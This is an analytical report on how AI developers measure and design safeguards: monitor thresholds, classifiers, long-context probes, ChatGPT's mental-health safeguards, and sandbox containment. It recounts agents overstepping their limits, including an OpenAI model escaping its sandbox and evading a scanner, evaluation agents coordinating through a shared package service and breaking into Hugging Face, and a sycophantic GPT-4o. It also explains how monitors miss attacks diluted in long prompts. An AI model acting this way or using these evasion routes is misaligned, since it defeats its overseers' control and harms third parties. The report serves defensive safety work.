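A designer who knows the base rate of harmful actions can estimate how many false alarms a threshold avoids for each extra harmful action it misses. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, adding auto mode's second stage to its first prevents about 81,000 false alarms per million actions but lets through 104 more harmful actions, or about 780 false alarms avoided per extra miss. If each false alarm takes a minute of the user's time, the second stage is worth having as long as the average extra miss does less harm than losing 13 hours of that time.

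At 1 harmful action in 100,000, the second stage avoids about 78,000 false alarms for each extra harmful action it misses, and the limit rises to 1,300 hours. Rarer harm therefore justifies a more permissive monitor, unless each case is very damaging. A lost branch might take a day to rebuild, but a leaked customer database could do more harm than all the false alarms avoided.

Using the same threshold for every action is therefore a poor compromise. Anthropic has since made some rules absolute. By August, it had designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even at the user's request. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

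The designer can also make each false alarm less disruptive. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than a way around the block. Anthropic reports that a false alarm usually leads to one retry, and that false alarms would be a serious problem in long tasks if each one ended the session. Auto mode therefore remains usable at a precision that would make Axelsson's detector useless. His alarms went to a security officer with other duties, and he cites research from power stations and factories suggesting that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

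Letting the agent continue after a block is also risky, because an overeager agent may attempt the same thing in another form. If the monitor had an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, at least one of two attempts would get through 31% of the time. Auto mode reduces this risk by going back to asking the user once blocked actions reach a limit.

If people review the alarms, the base rate determines how many reviewers the designer needs and how many harmful actions they will find. At five minutes each, the 4,826 blocked actions in the first column of the table would take about 400 hours to review and would include 830 harmful ones. In the second column, reviewers would spend about 330 hours to find eight harmful actions. Few companies would pay for that, and the reviewers would soon be as inattentive as users with approval fatigue. At such a low base rate, the designer would do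 better to add another automatic stage, or to have the monitor grade its alarms by severity, as OpenAI's internal monitor does, and send people only the most severe.

A second stage helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Both of auto mode's stages use the same model and the same input, so whatever misleads one may mislead the other. A system Anthropic built for chat conversations partly avoids this problem by combining two different kinds of classifier.

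### Constitutional classifiers on production traffic

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is and isn't allowed. The first version, described by Sharma and colleagues (2025) in *Constitutional Classifiers*, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Anthropic's chat service and made the model 23.7% more expensive to run.

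Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a newer version with two stages. The first is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the model produces internally as it writes a reply. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model produces those numbers anyway. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. When Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 past jailbreak attempts, two language models' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with a language model's. Combining a probe with a language model also stopped more attacks than either did alone. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% more computation.

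Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for two earlier versions of their classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, the same two versions refused only 0.073% and 0.038%. The public data had overstated the refusal rate, in one case by a factor of more than two. This did not harm users, but the classifiers could have been stricter and still met the 0.1% target, perhaps catching more attacks.

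Cunningham and colleagues tested the newest version in a shadow deployment, in which a monitor runs on real traffic without affecting what users receive. The test ran throughout December 2025 on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all queries for refusal. Some of those queries presumably should have been refused, so the system would have wrongly refused at most 0.05% of queries.

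Most of the reduction in refusals seems to have come before the new design. The paper compares this 0.05% with the first version's 0.38%, a sevenfold improvement, but it also gives a production refusal rate of 0.073% for its own implementation of the previous generation. The new system improves more clearly on computing power, needing only 3.5% of what the previous generation used.

Misses are again harder to measure than false alarms. Anthropic paid people to attack the new system, and they found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours. Attackers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation. At that rate, we would expect about four in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The new system is probably harder to break, but the difference could be due to chance.

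Sometimes a designer has to set thresholds before seeing real traffic. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to block almost all questions about biology, because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. It had also widened what it calls the safety margin for cybersecurity, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), another classifier added that month blocks one reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

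Anthropic made these false alarms less disruptive by passing blocked requests to a less capable model, so users still got an answer. It then spent several weeks rewriting the biology classifier's constitution with advice from experts and retraining the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. The company says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on dangerous requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate before or after the change, so readers can't tell whether the new version lets through a larger share of dangerous requests.

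## Safeguards tested on short tasks and used on long ones

An error rate holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. For example, Anthropic's classifiers refused fewer conversations in production than in the public collection used to set their thresholds. Machine-learning researchers call this change in conditions a distribution shift. The people, language, tools or task length may differ between the test and real use. Length is easy to measure, yet safeguards at OpenAI and Google DeepMind worked worse on long inputs or tasks than on short ones.

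A longer task gives an agent more chances to do harm. Suppose the agent has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of taking an unwanted action at each step. The chance of at least one unwanted action is 0.1% in a task of ten steps and 63% in a task of 10,000 steps. A test made of ten-step tasks would almost never show the problem. The chance per step may also rise as the model loses track of instructions it received hours earlier. Some harm also comes from a combination of steps that a reviewer would accept individually.

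### An agent that kept trying

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI had an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. It had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when the company put the model into limited internal use.

Many safeguards for agents check each action separately, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. This is often enough if the agent gives up when it meets a restriction, as OpenAI's earlier models usually did, but the new model often kept trying.

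In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, which the company uses for messaging. The contest's instructions were to submit publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox blocked outside access, but after an hour the model found a weakness in it and published its work. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it.

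On another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked its first attempt, but the model found a way around it. The model wrote openly, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this. A monitor that read those comments would probably have caught it, but checking each command separately could not reveal what the commands would do together.

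OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured these failures. The company paused access to the model and built incident-derived evaluations, in which developers recreate the situation where a system misbehaved and check whether it does so again. These tests are close to real work in length and setting, which invented tests may not be. OpenAI found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in use, though it gives no figures. The tests cover only failures that somebody noticed, and training a model to pass them may not remove whatever caused the failures.

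One of OpenAI's other changes did address a possible cause. Its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions. OpenAI trained the new model to remember them, and the model then stayed within its instructions for longer.

OpenAI also added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory as it develops. If the agent seems to be bypassing a limit, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. The monitor OpenAI described in March reads a session only after it ends, which may be soon enough for a 20-minute session but not for one that runs for days.

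To test the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. But it doesn't report how many environments it replayed, how many misaligned actions the model took, or what share the safeguards caught. An increase from 20% to 50% would fit the description, and so would an increase from 50% to 95%.

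The replays also don't reproduce the original runs exactly. The model's choices are partly random and OpenAI could not rebuild every environment perfectly, so the model may not attempt the same thing twice. If the monitor raises no alarm, someone has to check whether it missed a bad action or the model behaved well. Running each environment many times and counting the misaligned actions and how many of them the monitor caught would give a usable detection rate.

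The low-severity label also needs care. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. In another, it tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines and failed. Little harm resulted, but this was partly luck. A designer would want to know whether the severity grades reflect what happened or what could have happened.

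OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of use. Without the number of sessions, that record doesn't give an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention. The record also depends on how quickly OpenAI notices problems, and OpenAI was slow to notice them in the Hugging Face incident that month.

### ChatGPT in long conversations

OpenAI had encountered the problem of length a year earlier in ChatGPT, where it arises in long conversations and in habits of use that build up over months. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

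OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests. The automated evaluations looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their results with those of users on the old one. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reaction.

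In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it gave too much weight to short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. The GPT‑4o update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model. Each rating reflected a user's reaction to one reply, not the effect of many replies over time. Someone may be pleased to hear that a quarrel with their sister was entirely the sister's fault, but be worse off after a month of hearing it.

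OpenAI's understanding of how people used ChatGPT was also out of date. The company writes that people had begun to use it for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had not seen as much a year before and had not made a primary focus. Sycophancy matters more in those conversations than when someone wants a recipe. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good, and to consider an extra phase of testing with volunteers.

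Four months later, OpenAI acknowledged a more serious weakness. It trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to direct people who mention suicide to professional help. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), these safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer the safeguards should have prevented. People who talk to a chatbot for hours during a crisis may need these safeguards most.

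OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million, and 0.15% of 900 million is 1.35 million people.

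An estimated 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would include about five. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change estimates considerably for events this rare. The estimates also don't separate long conversations from short ones, so they show how many people might need the safeguards, but not how many of those people talk long enough for the safeguards to weaken.

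In September 2025, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI was starting to send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which it says apply safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) records that the company released a retrained default model in October. OpenAI also built a test set of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations.

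In May 2026 OpenAI extended the safeguards beyond a single conversation. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes short "safety summaries" of earlier signs of serious risk, written by a separate model. ChatGPT can use these summaries for a limited time to interpret a request in a new chat that would look ordinary on its own. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to notice risk that becomes clear only over many messages.

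In long single conversations, these changes improved the rate of safe responses by 50% in tests about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in tests about harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, but if the 50% is a relative increase, at most two-thirds of responses were safe beforehand, since no rate can exceed 100%. That is far below the 95% from the previous October. The two results don't conflict, because the tests were different, but neither measures ChatGPT's overall reliability in long conversations.

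Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, gives a more recent figure that looks better. OpenAI claims that its newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. OpenAI has also retired GPT-4o.

A long conversation contains many responses, so even a low failure rate per response can mean that most long conversations include a failure. If each response had an independent 1% chance of breaking the policies, about 63% of conversations with 100 responses would contain at least one that did. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that share. A rate per conversation, broken down by length, would be more informative than a rate per response.

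Outside tests are less favourable than OpenAI's own. Mpathic tested several companies' models, and its co-founder, the psychologist Danielle Schlosser, says in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) that advice still tends to get worse in long conversations.

In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the version of ChatGPT for teenagers an unacceptable risk. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, in conversations of up to an hour, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts arrived only for much older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, according to BusinessToday's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*. If so, the alerts may depend on a long history that a new user doesn't have, which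 would be the opposite of the problem OpenAI described in 2025.

OpenAI rejects these findings. In the L.A. Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), the company says that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. That could explain the missing alerts on new accounts. It would not obviously explain why ChatGPT failed to refer testers to professional help in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute thought it should, since those referrals come from the model rather than the parental controls. But the institute set its own standard for when a referral was required, and clinicians differ on such questions. In OpenAI's research, experts agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

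### Probes trained on short prompts

Google DeepMind looked for a mismatch and found one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Like Anthropic's probes, they work on the model's internal numbers. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. But Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), so the probes would have to work on inputs much longer than those used in training.

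The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each token a score and averages the scores:

probe score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 5, each harmless token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average score above zero. A prompt with 100 harmful and 100 harmless tokens has an average of 2, so the probe flags it. If the same 100 harmful tokens are in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the harmless ones bring the average down to almost exactly −1, and the probe lets the prompt through even though the request is just as dangerous.

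An attention probe uses a weighted average, with more weight on the tokens it has learned to treat as important. That helps, but hundreds of thousands of tokens with a little weight each can still outweigh a few with a lot. Kramár and colleagues measured how both kinds performed, along with several alternatives:

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
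|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Probe using short windows of text | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The attention probe missed nearly nine in ten long attacks but raised almost no false alarms on long prompts, so a developer who reviewed only its alarms would not have noticed the failures.

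One remedy is to replace the average with a maximum, so that harmless text can't dilute a harmful passage. But among nearly a million tokens, a few harmless ones are likely to score highly by chance, and the probe that relied on its highest-scoring tokens flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise for further work. It calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of those averages, so a single odd token has less effect. It caught 97% of the long attacks, although it was trained only on short prompts.

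Another remedy is to use the probe for clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a language model. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. Training on long prompts also worked, but the developer has to be willing to pay for it.

Kramár and colleagues made the long prompts artificially, by adding whole collections of code to short requests until the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Real prompts vary in length, and a probe that fails at 900,000 tokens may do much better at 50,000. The 88% and 99% therefore describe an extreme case and don't estimate how many attacks the older probes would miss in real use.

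Other mismatches remained after the problem of length was solved. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them. The training set contained only 41 examples of the multi-turn attacks. Google used the findings when it deployed probes in Gemini.

### Whether usage data would have revealed the mismatches

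For the Gemini probes, measuring prompt lengths would have been enough to reveal the mismatch. A provider can do this without reading anyone's text, and comparing the results with the lengths in the training data takes minutes. Prompt lengths wouldn't show how many attacks the probes miss, though. Measuring that requires long prompts known to be harmful, and these are so rare in ordinary traffic that making them artificially was a reasonable choice.

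OpenAI could similarly have compared the number of messages in real ChatGPT conversations with the number in its tests. Grouping conversations by topic would have shown how many of the long ones involved people in distress. To discover that the safeguards weakened, OpenAI would also have had to grade the replies at different points in those conversations, for example after five messages and after 200. It had the conversations, at least from people who let it use their data, so it could probably have measured the decline before August 2025.

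The sycophantic update is a harder case. Data on topics would have shown the growth in personal advice, which was a reason to test for sycophancy, but data on user satisfaction favoured the update. OpenAI has since tried using a model to search past conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse. It finds that conversations with these signs are about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. But a user who enjoys being flattered may show no such signs until much later, if at all.

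OpenAI published a method in June 2026 that replays real conversations and has the new model write the last reply in each. This might have exposed the flattery before release by showing how the update answered people asking for advice, if someone had checked the answers for sycophancy. Williams and colleagues note that replacing only the last reply may miss how a user and a model adapt to each other over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their estimates, but sycophancy that builds up gradually might be an exception.

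Past data would have helped least with the long-running model, because nobody had used a model that worked for so long and so there were no records of how one behaves. OpenAI's limited, monitored release was in effect the first measurement of that behavior. OpenAI also warns that past traffic may not match the way people use a more capable model.

The monitor that OpenAI described in March had already recorded a coding agent trying several ways around a restriction, although the July post says that earlier models would simply stop when they met one. A designer who had seen that record could have built a test that gave the agent hours rather than minutes to get past a restriction.

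## Containment boundaries and the assumptions behind them

The designer of a containment boundary decides what to allow based on beliefs about the agent and its users. A rule that blocks every network connection needs less data than a monitor, because it works however often the agent tries to connect and the designer doesn't have to know the base rate. But an agent can do little useful work without some files, some software and, often, some connection to the outside.

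Suppose a coding agent works in a sandbox and can reach only an internal service that supplies software packages. The designer has to guess what the agent will try if a package it needs is missing. The designer also has to know everything the package service can do, because an agent may use it for something other than getting packages. The company's security staff may also need to see inside the sandbox to investigate a theft. The boundary can fail if the designer is wrong about any of this.

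### Three boundaries at Anthropic

In its May 2026 account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic describes several risks it had missed. One involved the prompt that asks Claude Code users whether they trust a project folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people outside the company reported a group of vulnerabilities, three of which took effect before the user answered. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup. Programmers often open other people's projects, for example to review a proposed change, so an attacker could have written those settings.

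Claude Code's designers had assumed that files on the user's machine were safe to process before the user gave consent. Claude Code now waits for the user's consent before it reads or acts on a project's settings. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a local project as warily as a request from the internet.

The theft of files from Claude Cowork through an approved destination, described earlier, also resulted from a mistaken assumption. Anthropic had thought of its list of approved destinations as a filter on where data could go, but approving a destination gave the agent access to every function available there. Anthropic's own service was on the list, and it offered functions that Claude Cowork's users did not need the agent to have. Anthropic added a check inside the virtual machine that lets a request through only if it belongs to the user's own session. The check has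 to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Claude Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

The virtual machine also shut out companies' own security software. Anthropic had designed the boundary to limit what the agent could reach, and learned from customers' security teams that they needed to see inside. It has not fully solved this problem. Administrators can export logs of the agent's activity afterwards, which may explain a theft but can't stop it. Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

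Anthropic also had to move part of the boundary because of a problem that appeared in use. The whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the agent could not help the user fix it. Anthropic moved the agent outside the machine, but the code the agent executes still runs inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits which files and connections that code can reach.

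### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI began with an assumption that agents in separate sandboxes would work independently. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work because those safeguards would have hidden what the models could do. Safety therefore depended heavily on containment. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal package service.

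In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI lists the risks that its network controls were meant to address: uncontrolled outgoing traffic, connections to forbidden destinations, and too little visibility into what a model did on the network. The list does not include communication between agents, but the package service did not isolate its users from one another, and agents could leave messages for each other there without exploiting any flaw.

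Isolating agents from one another limits how far one agent's discovery can spread. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past a boundary. If the agents can't communicate, about one of them gets out on average. If they share what they find, there is a 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%, chance that at least one finds a way and all 1,200 can use it, so the expected number that can get out rises to about 840. Sharing can also help agents find a way out that none would have found alone. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the July agents together reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached by itself.

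The first warning signs appeared in training. On 12 May, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note on the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw both an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't explain what the team did with this information.

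On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator rights over the service the day before and kept using them for about a week.

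The agents' activity crashed the package service on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. The responders shut it down, closed the routes they knew about and put a rebuilt version online. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant, although on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. The repairs therefore addressed the agents' administrator rights but not their communication. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July agents had regained internet access and built a new message board.

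From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI began to suspect its own agents only on 20 July, while investigating another internal alert from 19 July.

The delay since May had also affected the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI trained it while the message board and the unintended internet access were available, and sometimes rewarded it for results it had obtained by forbidden means. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, had risen sharply.

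OpenAI also had data that could have shown where trouble was most likely. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. A designer with these figures could have watched the agents on unsolved tasks most closely, or given them a way to report that a task was impossible.

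### What the outside investigators could confirm

OpenAI's technical report and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research appeared on the same day. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

| Point in OpenAI's account | What Wijk and colleagues could establish |
|---|---|
| Agents communicated although OpenAI meant to isolate them | Confirmed: about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
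| Staff saw related behaviour in late May | Partial support: researchers they spoke to said the models had been making such message boards since at least May |
| The alert on 27 June did not stop the evaluation | Outside their remit |
| No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning | Outside their remit |
| OpenAI's current monitor would have raised the alarm before the break-in | Outside their remit |

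OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events in May. By agreement, the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They saw only one transcript from before the package service was rebuilt, and they could not run the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They also acknowledge that some of their decisions about the text were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

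The evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, therefore comes mainly from the company itself. Its admissions about May and June are probably true, since they make it look worse, but they may be incomplete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the technical report for containing no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. Without it, we don't know why the evaluation was allowed to continue on 27 June, which was the most important decision. The staff may have thought that strange network activity was normal in a test of hacking ability, or they may not have had the authority to stop it. These explanations would call for different remedies.

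Outside investigators may find it harder to get such access again. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the incident. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), one of them fears that the company will use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI says that it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute, and that it is still committed to working with outside evaluators.

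### Whether a monitor would have caught it

OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it used them mainly on its internal coding agents and also on many of its most advanced training runs. OpenAI states that the monitors did not run on the evaluations in this incident, but it doesn't say whether they covered the training runs in May. The test required switching off the safeguards that block cyberattacks, but a monitor that only read the agents' reasoning and alerted staff would not have interfered with the test.

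OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been around 10 July at the latest, about nine days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. The claim is plausible because the agents were open about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway.

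Still, the comparison favours the monitor. During its investigation, OpenAI used what it learned to improve its monitoring for the kinds of behaviour in this incident. If the current monitor includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on the same incident that informed them, and the monitor may do less well on other kinds of attack. OpenAI also doesn't report how many false alarms the monitor would have raised among the tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations.

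Also, an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and staff correctly identified what the agents were doing.

### Which failures more data would have prevented

The four failures had different causes, and collecting more data on behaviour or use would not have been the best remedy for all of them.

| Failure | What would have helped | Main reason |
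|---|---|---|
| Settings took effect before consent | Ordinary security analysis would have sufficed | The program's own code shows what it does before the user answers |
| An approved destination allowed too much | Ordinary security analysis would have sufficed | Anthropic could list the functions of its own service |
| The virtual machine shut out security software | Usage data would have helped | The problem depended on how customers supervise their computers |
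| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | The data existed and nobody acted on it | Staff saw the message board in late May and again in late June |

A reviewer could have found the flaw in the early settings by checking which of the program's startup steps used files from a folder the user had not yet approved. Usage data could have shown how often people open strangers' projects, and so how urgent the problem was. But the flaw was worth fixing even if people rarely did this, and outsiders found it without that data.

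The approved destination is a slightly harder case. Records of normal traffic would have shown which of the destination's functions Claude Cowork used, and Anthropic could have blocked the rest, but its engineers could have learned the same thing from the product's code. Records of the theft would have been little use, because an approved request looks normal in a log. Anthropic makes this point about attacks in which planted instructions lead an agent to send data out. It also says that the standard security components in its products held up, while the parts it built itself, including the one that checked destinations, had flaws. That is a reason to give new components the most thorough security review.

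Software outside a virtual machine can't easily monitor activity inside it, so engineers could have predicted the technical problem with Claude Cowork through security analysis, but not how much customers would mind. A programmer working alone might never notice, while a bank might be unable to use the product without live monitoring. Anthropic could have found this out before launch by interviewing security teams about how they supervise employees' computers. Logs of the agent's activity would not have helped, since a company that rejects the product doesn't produce any.

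Part of the Hugging Face incident could also count as a failure of ordinary security analysis, because a reviewer could have noticed that supposedly isolated agents shared a service to which they could all write. But the agents also used previously unknown flaws, which a design review might well have missed. Apart from anything OpenAI could have learned in advance, its staff had seen the assumption of isolation fail by late May and traced the activity on 27 June. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) likewise concludes that the company overlooked or did not act on several warning signs. OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in its accompanying post that they "should have".

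Two OpenAI employees had also warned executives, months before the incident, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times investigation republished in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper saw messages describing the employees' concerns, but its sources are unnamed. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes all such concerns seriously.

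### A threshold for action

Measurement could have prevented the break-in only if OpenAI had decided in advance which findings would make it stop the evaluation. A threshold for action pairs an observation with a required response and the person who must carry it out. For this evaluation, the threshold might have been that if agents in separate sandboxes exchange messages, the on-call engineer pauses the run until someone has explained how they did it. Under that rule, the staff who found the message board on 27 June would have had to pause the evaluation, even if they had not predicted an attack on another company.

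OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind. When one of its reasoning monitors raises an alert of the highest severity, it pages staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule makes pausing the default, whereas in June staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Pausing by default will sometimes interrupt harmless work.

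The 30-minute rule might not have covered either of the early warnings, because OpenAI describes it as applying to alerts from its reasoning monitors. People noticed the behaviour in May, and the June alert came from a network security tool. OpenAI plans broader triggers that would include security alerts, reports from employees and unauthorised communication between agents, but it was still developing them in August.

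OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also rebuilding its containment to assume that agents may take over any single sandbox, service or machine. High-risk code has to run in a virtual machine behind two independent layers of network limits, so that one flaw should not let an agent out.

A threshold also requires a way to stop the agents. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, cited a more recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations across the company and to end them automatically if paged staff don't respond. It could test these tools as it tests its monitors, by triggering them during harmless runs and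 recording how long the agents keep working.

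## Who holds the data, and what rules require

Most of the safeguards described so far come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Sorting them by when the company used data on real behaviour or use gives:

| Practice | Cases |
|---|---|
| Data gathered before the design or launch | Anthropic based auto mode's block rules on its incident log, and tried out its newest constitutional classifiers in a shadow deployment |
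| Data gathered after launch and used in a redesign | Anthropic moved most approvals to a monitor after users approved 93% of prompts; OpenAI added a monitor of whole trajectories after its long-running model got past its limits, and strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards after they weakened in long conversations |
| No published data behind the design | Anthropic chose Claude Cowork's fixed boundary from expectations about office workers; OpenAI assumed that agents in separate sandboxes would work alone |

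Data collected after one safeguard launches can inform the design of the next. Anthropic had an incident log to build auto mode from because people were already using Claude Code with approval prompts. A new kind of product has no such record, so its first safeguards tend to rest on expectations about users and agents.

### What other developers publish

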